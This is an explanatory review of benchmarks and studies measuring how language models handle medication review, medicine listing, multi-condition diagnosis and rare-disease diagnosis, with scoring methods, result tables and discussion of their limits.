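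A reviewer who considered her conditions one at a time would make the same recommendations, because aspirin and statins help prevent heart attacks in people with coronary disease, and ACE inhibitors and beta-blockers are standard treatments for heart failure. But much of the benefit of preventive drugs comes over years, while side effects such as bleeding or low blood pressure can begin at once. The clinician judged that stopping the drugs was appropriate end-of-life planning, and wrote that restarting them might have been right for someone younger and more robust.

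The clinician saw only the same data as the system, and the record did not include her wishes or the goals of her care. The clinician was therefore also inferring why she had stopped the drugs, although the inference is reasonable. The best response might have been to ask whether someone had stopped them deliberately. The error was partly the model's because its instructions included a warning about frailty, but the gaps in the record and a test that allowed no questions also contributed.

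### Conflicts between single-disease guidelines

The woman's kidney disease is another reason not to follow each guideline separately. In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (2015), Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues checked the drugs recommended in NICE guidelines for type 2 diabetes, heart failure and depression for conflicts with 11 other common conditions and the drugs recommended for those conditions. They used the BNF's warnings to decide which conflicts were potentially serious.

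| Guideline | Conflicts with another condition | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Conflicts with another drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 27 | 133 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 10 | 111 |
| Depression | 6 | 6 | 89 |

The guidelines mentioned very few of these conflicts. The heart failure guideline discussed none of its 111 conflicts between drugs, and the diabetes guideline discussed two of 133. The BNF's label describes how severe the harm would be, not how likely it is, so many of these combinations are acceptable with monitoring. The guidelines date from 2006 to 2011, so the exact counts are out of date. But Dumbreck and colleagues point out that no paper guideline could list every combination. A system that has learned the guidelines for each disease may therefore have learned little about how to reconcile them.

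A drug that helps one condition can make another worse. A 76-year-old woman in the NHS study had both atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and heart failure. She took verapamil, which slows the heart in atrial fibrillation but is dangerous in heart failure. The system flagged the danger but recommended stopping the drug immediately without addressing what would then control her heart rate, which was the failure that could have caused severe harm.

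Another patient with the same two conditions had low blood pressure and was taking several drugs that lower it. The system rightly recommended stopping one, but chose nebivolol, a beta-blocker that was also keeping the patient's heart rate down. Stopping amlodipine would have been safer.

A conflict can also develop through a chain of treatments. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 76-year-old woman who needed aspirin after a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The aspirin gave her an ulcer, so she needed a drug to reduce stomach acid, and that drug worsened her osteoporosis. The researchers preferred replacing the aspirin with clopidogrel, which is less likely to cause ulcers, and then stopping the acid-reducing drug, but they also accepted answers that kept it.

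Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three other models of its generation on this case and three others. The best models gave correct advice that addressed every clinical goal, but left out some necessary steps. Simulating a discussion between several specialists worked no better than simulating a single general practitioner. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

### How reliable the marks are

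The NHS results depend on one clinician's judgement, and another might have marked some cases differently. The clinician often disagreed even with the prescribing safety indicators. Of the 73 patients who met one of the eight correctly implemented indicators, the clinician saw no need to act on the indicator for 22. For patients with asthma on a beta-blocker, the clinician agreed with the indicator in only six cases out of ten.

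The clinician also saw the system's output while marking, which risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Normand and colleagues tried to measure this with their repeat runs. The system again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged the first time, but again cleared only 62.9% of those it had cleared. From these rates, they calculated an expected agreement with the clinician on 87.8% of patients. The actual agreement was 95.7%, and they consider the 7.9 percentage point difference the minimum effect of anchoring.

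This calculation does not establish a minimum, because a system can be right more often than two of its runs agree. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, two runs on the same patient will agree only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Anchoring is likely anyway, because a clinician who has to search through hundreds of entries can easily overlook a problem that the system also overlooked. Complex patients tend to have longer records, so the system's true scores for them may be even lower than the study found. The repeat runs also suggest that the 100% sensitivity was partly luck, since the system would probably miss a few of the 206 patients in another run.

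The system also has more chances to make a mistake when a patient takes more medicines. The scoring reduces this effect by giving partial credit, but does not remove it. A single missed problem halves the recall score, whether the patient has two problems or six. For a patient with no problems, the system gets full marks if it makes one correct yes-or-no decision, and such patients are probably more common among those on few medicines. The average score could therefore fall as the number of medicines rises, even if the system judged each medicine equally well in every patient. The study does not report errors per medicine, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 0.83 to 0.65 this explains.

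### Listing a patient's medicines

A simpler task removes part of this ambiguity. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) gave five models the medication histories of 200 computer-generated patients and asked only for a list of the drugs each patient was currently taking. The patients had between one and 16 active medicines. Recall was the share of these that the model listed. If a model had the same chance of missing each medicine, its recall would be the same for patients with one medicine or ten.

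The recall of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 0.96 for patients with one active medicine to 0.24 for those with 11. Llama-3.1-8B's recall fell from nearly perfect to about 0.80 for patients with ten or more. The recall of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect up to 16 medicines. The length of the patient's history made no difference to any model's recall, so the small models seem to have had trouble producing long lists rather than reading long records.

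The layout of the record also affected accuracy. Mistral-7B's average F1 score was 0.72 when it received raw computer code and 0.91 when it received plain sentences with the current medicines first. Llama-3.3-70B did worst with a timeline that mixed current and past prescriptions, where it scored zero for 25 of the 200 patients. Many of its apparent errors were only differences in wording, such as adding a code number to the right drug's name, because Pator accepted only exact matches. However, real records are messier than simulated ones and would probably lower the scores.

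The NHS system used a larger model than any in this study, so its lower scores for complex patients are unlikely to be mainly due to trouble listing many medicines. Deciding what to do about the medicines is a much harder task. The cheaper models that a hospital might run on its own computers could struggle with both tasks.

### Later tests with stronger models

The NHS team could not run the largest models inside its secure system, and the alternatives it tried all did worse than gpt-oss-120b. The comparison favoured gpt-oss-120b because the answer key came from a clinician's comments on that model's output.

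Stronger models still make similar mistakes. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, gives examples in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked facts stated in the patient's record or failed to draw the right conclusion from raw observations. The examples are illustrative, so they do not show how common such errors are. In diagnosis, *CLIMB* (2026) finds that models often miss a patient's second condition.

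*PRISMATIC* (2026) offers some evidence that complex cases are harder not only because they give a model more chances to make a mistake. It tested older models on prescribing cases at three levels of complexity. Without worked examples, GPT-4o matched the reference answer exactly in 4.1% of the simplest cases and 0.3% of the most complex. An exact match is harder when the answer is longer, but GPT-4o's precision also fell, from 52% to 19%.

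Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with newer models in *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity*. They used published guidelines to build 201 cases of older patients with several conditions. A fully correct answer had to recommend the right drug, identify what to avoid, give the necessary cautions and name a suitable alternative. It also had to contain nothing unsafe and link its claims to evidence.

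| Model | Fully correct, several conditions | Fully correct, single disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 93% |

The gap probably exaggerates the effect of having several conditions. The 612 single-disease cases came from different guidelines and required the model to choose from a fixed set of drugs, which is easier.

The results on the 201 cases follow a similar pattern to the NHS results. All three models identified at least 98% of the drugs to avoid and almost never recommended anything unsafe. They did much worse on other parts of the plan, including cautions such as monitoring or dose limits, where GPT-5 had an F1 score of 41% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 47%.

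Wang and colleagues also built their own system, which applies rules drawn from guidelines and got 92% of the 201 cases fully correct. The answer key was also based on guidelines, so the system's advantage came partly from having access to the relevant information. The result suggests that the general models may have lacked relevant guideline details as well as judgement.

Letting a model ask questions may not remedy the overconfidence seen in the NHS study. In a further 76 cases, Wang and colleagues withheld important safety facts and let each model ask up to three questions. GPT-5 got 3% of the cases fully correct, Claude Opus 4.6 got 5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 8%. The researchers' own system got only 24%.

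Clinicians judged the answers less harshly. Three of them reviewed Gemini's output on 40 cases, 20 from each set of patients with several conditions, without knowing which system had produced it. They rated its correctness 3.8 out of 5 on average, and in two cases at least two of the three considered its advice potentially unsafe. Many of the answers that fail an all-or-nothing test are therefore probably incomplete rather than dangerous, although a doctor would still have to notice what was missing.

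## Diagnosing several conditions in one patient

A patient with new symptoms may have more than one condition. Most tests of how well language models diagnose patients accept only one answer, so they don't measure whether a model would have found a second condition.

*CLIMB*, which Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whether AI can identify all of a patient's conditions. Its patients are artificial and have between one and four conditions, so the number can vary while the task stays the same. The conditions include short-term illnesses such as influenza and bronchitis, so patients with several conditions do not necessarily have multimorbidity, which refers to long-term conditions.

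### How CLIMB builds a patient

The source material comes from ePOCT+ and DDXPlus. ePOCT+ is a branching set of questions and tests that helps health workers diagnose sick children under 15, and researchers have tested it in clinics in Tanzania. DDXPlus is a public collection of about 1.3 million computer-generated patient records. It covers 49 conditions that can involve a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing, and each patient has exactly one of them.

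The program that generates the patients works in four steps:

1. It chooses the conditions. It draws the first according to how common each condition is. For each further one, it multiplies a condition's prevalence by a factor for every condition already chosen. The factor is the rate at which two conditions occur together divided by the rate expected by chance. If 10% of children have one condition, 5% have another and 1% have both, the factor is 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.05), or 2.
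2. It collects findings for each condition. From ePOCT+ it takes the answers along one path that leads to the diagnosis. From DDXPlus it takes the record of a patient with that condition, of the right sex and a similar age.
3. It merges the findings. A symptom present in either DDXPlus record is present in the merged one, and a severity rating takes the higher value. If two answers contradict each other, or if a condition has no finding of its own left, the program tries again.
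4. It adds one or two unrelated complaints, since real patients have those too.

The factors in the first step for ePOCT+ come from 36,779 records of real consultations. DDXPlus has no patients with two conditions, so the researchers had a language model estimate how often its conditions occur together. Clinicians checked the list of pairs that the program treats as impossible.

The test has 1,600 patients, with 200 from each source for each number of conditions. A typical DDXPlus record has 15 findings for a patient with one condition and 38 for a patient with four, not counting the unrelated complaints.

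### The consultation and the scores

The language model being tested plays the doctor. It starts with the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, plus a list of possible diagnoses, and can ask up to 20 questions before it answers. It is told that the patient may have more than one disease and that it should keep investigating after finding one.

A second language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plays the patient, using the list of findings but not the diagnoses. In a preliminary check, it answered correctly for every symptom the patient had but for only 83% of those the patient did not have, so it may sometimes have misled the model being tested. In a separate version of the test, the model being tested receives all the findings at once and asks no questions.

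*CLIMB* reports two main scores. Exact-set recovery counts an answer only if it includes every true diagnosis and no others. Jaccard overlap gives partial credit by dividing the number of diagnoses that appear in both the model's answer and the true set by the number that appear in either.

Suppose a patient has influenza and a middle-ear infection:

| Model's answer | Jaccard overlap | Exact set? |
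|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 1/2 | No |
| Influenza, bronchitis | 1/3 | No |
| Influenza, ear infection, bronchitis | 2/3 | No |
| Influenza, ear infection | 1 | Yes |

### Results by number of conditions

The researchers tested six models. The table gives exact-set recovery for two of them.

| Source and model | Information | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, GPT-5.6 | Full record | 30% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
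| DDXPlus, GPT-5.6 | Conversation | 27% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| DDXPlus, Gemini-3.8-Flash | Full record | 76% | 23% | 4% | 0% |
| DDXPlus, Gemini-3.8-Flash | Conversation | 22% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| ePOCT+, GPT-5.6 | Full record | 39% | 24% | 12% | 10% |
| ePOCT+, GPT-5.6 | Conversation | 18% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| ePOCT+, Gemini-3.8-Flash | Full record | 34% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| ePOCT+, Gemini-3.8-Flash | Conversation | 22% | 8% | 7% | 2% |

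Scores were lower when the model had to ask questions in conversation than when it had the full record, but as conditions were added, the Jaccard overlap fell by a similar amount on average in both settings. Asking questions therefore seems to be a separate difficulty from finding several conditions.

All six models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, partly to save money. The researchers also cite evidence that reasoning models lose just as much accuracy in long conversations. This evidence does not apply to the full-record scores, which might well be higher with reasoning on.

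A test that accepts any one true diagnosis can make a model look better as patients have more conditions, even as it becomes less likely to find them all. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finding each condition, independently of the others. Its chance of finding at least one is 50% for a patient with one condition, 75% with two and 94% with four. Its chance of finding all of them is 50%, 25% and 6%. In the *CLIMB* conversations too, models named at least one true condition for a larger share of patients as the number of conditions rose, while exact-set recovery fell almost to zero.

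Part of the rise came from models listing more diagnoses for patients with more conditions. When limited to one diagnosis, Gemma-4 gave a correct one for 54% of patients with one condition, 56% with two, 34% with three and 42% with four. These results show no sign of a rise, though each group had only 50 patients.

### Comparison with simple multiplication

Some of the fall in exact-set recovery is unavoidable. If a model recovers each condition with probability p and its errors are independent, it recovers all k conditions with probability p^k. The table below uses each model's full-record score for one condition as p.

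| Conditions | GPT-5.6, predicted | GPT-5.6, actual | Gemini-3.8-Flash, predicted | Gemini-3.8-Flash, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 10% | 58% | 23% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 44% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

GPT-5.6's results on DDXPlus closely match the prediction, whereas Gemini's fall much faster. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 30% counts only patients for whom GPT-5.6 named the right condition and nothing else, and it often added other diagnoses. Its average Jaccard overlap for patients with one condition was 0.55. An answer with one right and one wrong diagnosis scores only 0.5, so GPT-5.6 must have included the right condition for at least about 80% of these patients. If naming all of a patient's conditions depended only on recognising each one, a rate of 80% would mean naming every condition for about 64% of patients with two and 41% of those with four.

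Listing extra diagnoses also makes fewer answers wrong when patients have more conditions. A model that always lists two diagnoses can be exactly right about a patient with two conditions, but never about a patient with one. This probably explains why both models' scores on ePOCT+ fell more slowly than they would if the one-condition score were multiplied by itself for each added condition. By that calculation, GPT-5.6 would have dropped from 39% at one condition to 2% at four, but it scored 10%.

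On the full DDXPlus records of patients with one condition, Gemini rarely named extra conditions. It named exactly the right condition and no others for 76% of these patients, and its average overlap with the correct diagnoses was 0.79. For patients with four conditions, its average overlap was 0.28. A model that named one of the four and nothing else would score 0.25, so Gemini may have kept giving very short answers.

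Looking only at answers with the right number of diagnoses reduces the effect of false additions. Across the six models with full records, 84% of these answers were correct for patients with one condition. Multiplying that rate by itself for each added condition would give 71%, 59% and 50% for two, three and four conditions, but the actual figures were 47%, 22% and 7%.

Recall here is the share of a patient's true conditions that a model names, so it should not fall just because a patient has more of them. Even with the full record, average recall across the six models fell from 89% for patients with one condition to 55% for those with four. In conversation, it fell from 70% to 32%.

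### Whether the record contains the answer

Merging several records might have made some patients impossible to diagnose. To check, the researchers trained a logistic regression on 79,877 other patients generated by the same DDXPlus program. This simple statistical method gives each finding a weight for or against each condition and adds up the weights.

| Conditions | Logistic regression | Best language model |
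|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 2.5% |

The information needed to identify the full set is therefore present in most DDXPlus records. The comparison is less informative about medical skill, because the regression could learn patterns specific to the program that generated the patients, while the language models were given no examples and had to rely on general medical knowledge. If DDXPlus links symptoms to diseases in unrealistic ways, a good doctor would also score lower.

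Some labels also overlap. Influenza, for instance, can count as an upper respiratory tract infection, and a doctor might reasonably name only one of the two. The researchers therefore left such pairs out of one of their later experiments. They did not test doctors, so nobody knows what score a competent clinician would get.

The regression did even better on ePOCT+, at 99% to 100%, but those records are short and repetitive. When the researchers generated new ePOCT+ patients, 43% were identical to one already in the test.

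Merging cases is another limitation because it assumes that the findings of two diseases add up. In a real patient, one disease can hide the signs of another, and a drug for one can cause symptoms that look like those of another. Real cases could therefore be harder to diagnose than the merged ones, though they could also be easier because a doctor can examine the patient, order tests and see whether a first treatment works.

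### Poor questions and poor use of the answers

A model could miss a second condition because it never asks about that condition or because it misreads the answers. To tell these causes apart, the researchers built pairs of patient records from seven respiratory conditions. One patient in each pair had a single condition, and the other had that condition plus a second. Both started with the same complaint. GPT-5.6 chose its questions from a fixed menu of 49. A program answered them from the record, which avoided the errors a simulated patient could introduce.

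For comparison, a decision tree chose questions from the same menu, each time picking the one that most reduced uncertainty about the diagnoses. GPT-5.6 and a logistic regression then each made a diagnosis from the same sets of answers. The table shows how often the diagnosis matched the exact set of conditions.

| Source of the answers | GPT-5.6, 1 condition | GPT-5.6, 2 conditions | Regression, 1 condition | Regression, 2 conditions |
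|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | 33% | 14% | 74% | 46% |
| The tree's questions | 47% | 23% | 89% | 73% |
| The full record | 42% | 26% | 86% | 79% |

GPT-5.6 asked less useful questions than the tree, although it almost always asked 20 and the tree asked 10 or fewer on average. Its use of the answers was the bigger problem. For patients with two conditions, GPT-5.6 scored 9 percentage points higher with the answers to the tree's questions than with the answers to its own. When the regression used the answers to GPT-5.6's questions instead, the score rose by 32 points. These figures probably overstate the difference, because both the tree and the regression had trained on patients from the same source.

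Another test of ten models, *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), attributes more of the difficulty to the questions models ask. It identifies insufficient information gathering as a primary bottleneck in interactive diagnosis, even for models that reason well. Both findings can be true, since a model can ask poor questions and also make poor use of the answers.

### Anchoring, shared symptoms and extra questions

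Doctors also miss second diagnoses, and research on their errors offers two explanations. They may hold on to their first hypothesis (anchoring), or stop searching once they have found one diagnosis (satisfaction of search). Satisfaction of search is a known problem in radiology, where a reader who has found one abnormality on a scan may overlook another.

To test for anchoring, the researchers created 195 patients with two equally severe conditions. Each patient had two consultations with GPT-5.6, one opening with three findings that pointed to the first condition and the other with three that pointed to the second. GPT-5.6 named the condition whose findings came first 65% of the time and the other condition 32% of the time. It named both in only 17% of consultations. Each condition's findings came first in one of the two consultations, so the difference cannot be due to one disease being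 easier to recognise. The effect was smaller for Gemma-4, which named the condition whose findings came first 58% of the time and the other 41% of the time.

Three findings are a strong hint, but the main test opens with only one complaint. In a smaller analysis of four other models in that setting, the opening condition started 8 percentage points ahead of an equally severe second one, and its lead had grown to 16 points by the time the models stopped asking questions. After each question, a fresh copy of the model made these assessments from the transcript alone. The growing lead therefore suggests that the questions themselves favoured the opening condition, although the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

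The next experiment, which covered 97 patients, tested whether symptoms common to both conditions would help GPT-5.6 diagnose them. Every consultation opened with a symptom of the first condition, followed by two more that either belonged to that condition alone or could come from both. GPT-5.6 named the second condition in 51% of consultations with the shared symptoms and 37% of those without. It named both conditions in 32% and 27%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the gain in naming the second condition came from answers that left out the first.

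Satisfaction of search, or stopping too early after finding one diagnosis, explains little of the loss of accuracy in this test. GPT-5.6 normally stopped after about seven questions. To test whether continuing would help, the researchers removed its diagnosis from the conversation and told it to keep asking, up to 20 questions. After every question, a separate call to GPT-5.6 listed the diagnoses that the transcript supported. After 20 questions, the list contained on average 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions, 1.4 for those with three and 1.9 for those with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses, and the Jaccard overlap did not improve.

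Other studies have found similar behaviour, though not specifically in patients with several conditions. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on blood cancer cases that required them to request data over three rounds. The share of available data they requested fell from 57% to 26% in the final round, and the most accurate model reached only 68% accuracy. The main errors included anchoring and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon).

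In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model sorted 738 failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor initial hypotheses, 291 to premature closure and only 90 to inadequate investigations. These labels describe what the models did, but do not establish that the causes are the same as in a human doctor.

### Single-hypothesis tracking

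An appendix to *CLIMB* models this pattern mathematically by comparing two idealised doctors. The first, a set tracker, treats each diagnosis as a separate question. If a patient with influenza also has an ear infection, this doctor's chance of naming influenza should not change.

The second doctor, a single-hypothesis tracker, divides a total belief of 1 among all the candidate diagnoses, so more belief in one leaves less for the others. It asks only about findings relevant to the leading diagnosis. At the end it names every diagnosis whose share of belief reaches a threshold θ.

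Because the shares sum to 1, evidence for a second diagnosis lowers the share of the first. If influenza has a share of 0.9 and new symptoms give an ear infection 0.4, influenza can keep at most 0.6. The doctor also cannot name more than 1/θ diagnoses, where θ is the share a diagnosis needs to be named. With a threshold of 0.35, it names at most two, even if the patient has four.

The other consequence is that further questions soon seem pointless. The value of a question is how much it should reduce the doctor's uncertainty, measured in bits. If the doctor gives the leading diagnosis a share of 1 − ε, where ε is at most ½, and there are n candidates, no question can be worth more than

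h(ε) + ε log₂(n − 1), where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

If influenza has a 95% probability among 49 candidate diagnoses, the remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.57 bits, compared with 5.6 bits if all 49 were equally likely. A doctor who believes that only one diagnosis can be true therefore has little reason to keep looking once fairly sure of influenza.

The data fit the set tracker poorly. Recall for patients with one condition suggests that a set tracker with full records would find an average of 3.5 of four conditions, but the six models found 2.2. In conversation, a set tracker would find 2.8, but the models found 1.3. The conditions in the larger sets may have been harder to recognise, which could explain part of the shortfall.

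The pairs of respiratory patients avoid this problem because they show how often GPT-5.6 recognised the same condition with and without a second one. When GPT-5.6 was given the tree's answers, its recall of the first condition fell from 81% to 70% when the patient had a second. The regression's recall fell only from 93% to 90%, so the merged symptoms were still fairly easy to tell apart. When both were given the full record, GPT-5.6's recall again fell more than the regression's, but the difference could have been due to chance.

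This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.6 does not treat diagnoses as separate questions, but weaker evidence that it works like a single-hypothesis tracker. The researchers note that their shared-symptom experiment cannot distinguish the two, and they do not claim that the tracker describes how a language model computes its answer. GPT-5.6 also gave two or more diagnoses to 42% of the respiratory patients who had only one condition. It may have been listing rival explanations, as doctors do in a differential diagnosis, even though the instructions asked for diseases that were all present.

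### Tests based on real patients

Older models showed a similar gap in real hospital patients, finding most conditions but often not all of them. *ClinBench-HPB* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The cases included 50 inpatients with an average of nearly eight diagnoses each. The best model on these patients, a version of DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, found 74% of the diagnoses but found every diagnosis for only 22% of patients.

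Multiplying 0.74 across eight diagnoses (0.74^8) gives only 9%, which is lower than the actual score here. Some patients had fewer than eight diagnoses, which makes a full list easier to get right, and errors probably clustered in the difficult cases. Extra diagnoses also carried no penalty, unlike in *CLIMB*. Some cases were easy because a radiologist's report already named the disease.

Models can appear to find almost all of a patient's conditions when the test is more generous. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, used 1,000 real hospital admissions with about 14 diagnostic codes each, and reported that Gemini 2.5 found 97.4% of the diagnoses. They counted only diagnoses that another language model judged possible to infer from the record, and accepted a closely related disease when the data could not distinguish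 the two. They did not penalise incorrect extra diagnoses, because hospital billing codes leave out some conditions that patients have. One of their prompts asked for "as many potential diagnoses as possible".

That approach suits a tool meant to remind a doctor of possibilities, but it does not measure how many false leads the doctor would have to check. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a test of ten models, found that models with high recall achieved it by listing too many diagnoses. Even so, omissions were more common than invented clinical findings.

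*Dr. Assistant* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real-world counterpart to *CLIMB*. The researchers used 242 real Chinese cases with one to six diagnoses each. A language model played each patient, and the researchers scored the doctor model's diagnoses after five rounds of questions. They compared codes from the International Classification of Diseases and gave partial credit for near misses. An identical code scored 1, a code in the same narrow category scored 0.6, and a code that shared only the first letter scored 0.2. Their recall is the average credit across a patient's true diagnoses.

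| Model | 1 diagnosis | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Dr. Assistant | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's recall was lower in patients with more diagnoses, as in *CLIMB*. This is probably partly because GPT-5 listed an average of 1.8 diagnoses per case, too few to cover a patient with four.

Guo and colleagues used clinical guidelines and simulated consultations to train Dr. Assistant, a much smaller model, to question patients. Its recall was about the same for patients with four diagnoses as for those with one. This suggests that training can reduce the loss of recall, but the evidence is weak. The group with four diagnoses was probably small, and Dr. Assistant listed more diagnoses per case than GPT-5 (2.2 on average), which can raise recall. The model that played the patient also had the true diagnoses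 in its instructions, so it may have revealed some of them.

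## Language models against a phenotype-matching tool on 5,213 published cases

A patient with a rare genetic disease usually has one underlying diagnosis, but there are thousands of candidates, most of which a doctor will never have seen. Software that ranks these diseases from a patient's phenotype terms existed before today's language models. One such tool, Exomiser, is widely used in diagnostic laboratories and by the UK's Genomic Medicine Service. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) compared Exomiser with seven language models on the same 5,213 patients.

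### The cases and the prompts

The cases come from Phenopacket Store, a public collection of patient records that experts compile by hand from published case reports. Each record lists one patient's phenotype terms, 16 on average, including findings that doctors looked for and ruled out. The 5,213 patients had 378 genetic diseases and were described in 726 publications.

A program turned each record into a short description for the language models. The description gave the patient's sex, age when the disease began and age at the last examination, then listed the findings that were present and those that were absent. It left out the diagnosis and all genetic information. The models had to reply with a ranked list of diseases.

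Four of the models were general-purpose: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three, Meditron-70B, Meditron3-70B and Medfound-176B, were medical models. Most date from 2024, so they are about two years older than the strongest models now available.

Exomiser normally combines phenotype terms with a patient's DNA sequence. With both, it ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project, according to figures that Reese and colleagues cite. They ran it on phenotype terms alone because the language models received no genetic data, so the comparison leaves out much of what makes Exomiser useful in a clinic.

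### How Exomiser matches a patient to a disease

Exomiser compares a patient's findings with stored disease profiles and ranks the diseases by how well they match. Curators at the Human Phenotype Ontology create the profiles by reading the medical literature and recording which findings occur in which disease. Profiles exist for 8,333 rare diseases, according to *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025).

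Some findings are more informative than others. Thousands of diseases can cause seizures, so a seizure does little to narrow the search. A common way to account for this is to weight each finding by its information content. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines information content as minus the logarithm of the share of diseases that have the finding.

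Suppose a database holds 8,192 profiles, and a patient has seizures, short stature and inverted nipples. With invented counts and logarithms to base 2, the weights are:

| Finding | Profiles that include it | Share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | 2,048 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Short stature | 1,024 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Inverted nipples | 32 | 1/256 | 8 |

Disease A's profile includes seizures and short stature, and Disease B's includes only inverted nipples. Disease A matches two of the patient's three findings and scores 2 + 3 = 5. Disease B matches only one but scores 8, so it ranks higher.

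Near matches can also count, because the vocabulary arranges its terms from broad to specific. If Disease B's profile contained only the broader term "abnormal nipple", and 128 profiles included that term or a more specific one, the match would be worth −log₂(128/8,192), or 6, and Disease B would still come first.

Exomiser's own calculation also uses data from animals and from networks of related genes, according to *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

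### Marking free-text answers

Exomiser returns a code for each disease, so a program can check its answers against the correct code. When a language model returns a name instead, someone has to decide whether it means the same disease as the correct diagnosis. Of 36 earlier studies that Reese and colleagues found, 34 relied on people, usually doctors, to do this.

Many answers are close but not correct. In one published case, the diagnosis was a heart attack linked to pregnancy, probably caused by a tear in a coronary artery. GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around the time of birth. In another, the patient had a *Staphylococcus aureus* infection of the blood and of an artificial blood vessel. GPT-4 suggested an infected heart valve and didn't name the bacterium. Doctors could reasonably disagree about how much credit these answers deserve.

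In an earlier study of GPT-4 that Reese and colleagues cite, two scorers agreed on only 66% of 80 such cases. A later study, *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, reports 72% agreement on 100 cases. Its scorers used a scale with several levels, so some disagreements were probably about how close an answer came rather than whether it was correct.

Reese and colleagues replaced the human markers with a program. It looked up each answer in Mondo, a catalogue that links the different names and codes for each disease. If it found no exact name or synonym, it used the most similar entry above a set similarity threshold. It then compared the matched entry with the true diagnosis.

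The program also accepted a broader name as correct if the true diagnosis was a close subtype of it. For example, geleophysic dysplasia, an inherited disorder that causes very short stature, has several genetic subtypes that only a DNA test can tell apart. The program accepted "geleophysic dysplasia" for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2. The same rule applied to Exomiser, which tends to name exact subtypes.

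The program could not match 6% of the language models' answers to any disease, and some of these may have been correct. If the rate was the same for first-place answers and every unmatched one was correct, a model's recall at 1 would rise by about 6 percentage points, only half the gap between Exomiser and the best language model.

Jiang and colleagues checked a similar marking program on answers from smaller language models. Two clinical experts reviewed 400 answers that the program had failed to match. About half of a random sample of unmatched disease names were invalid or invented. The experts also found some real diseases that the program had missed, but adding them did not change whether any first-place answer was marked correct.

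### Results on the 5,213 cases

Exomiser had the correct diagnosis among its first one, three and ten suggestions more often than any of the language models.

| System | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, phenotype terms only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Medfound-176B | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

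Exomiser put the right disease first for about 620 more patients than o1-preview did, the best language model. It also led among patients with heart, nervous-system or immune-system findings, and whether patients had few or many recorded findings. All the medical models did worse than the general ones. Medfound's score probably reflects the version tested, because the version its developers had trained for diagnosis was not available.

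When the right disease was among the first ten suggestions, Exomiser ranked it first 61% of the time and o1-preview 64% of the time. The language model therefore ordered its list about as well as Exomiser did, and its main weakness was that the list often left out the right disease.

Part of Exomiser's lead in recall at 10 may be due to the language models' shorter lists. In the study by Chimirri and colleagues, which used similar prompts, two language models gave between five and six diagnoses per patient on average. Exomiser ranks far more than ten diseases, so it has more chances to include the correct one in its top ten. List length does not affect recall at 1, where Exomiser still led by 12 points.

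Even Exomiser left the correct diagnosis out of its first ten suggestions for four in ten patients. Real cases are harder than textbook ones, partly because patients often lack some of the typical findings. Reese and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of 63 "textbook-like descriptions" of genetic conditions, in which language models included the correct diagnosis in their first ten suggestions for 81% to 89% of the descriptions.

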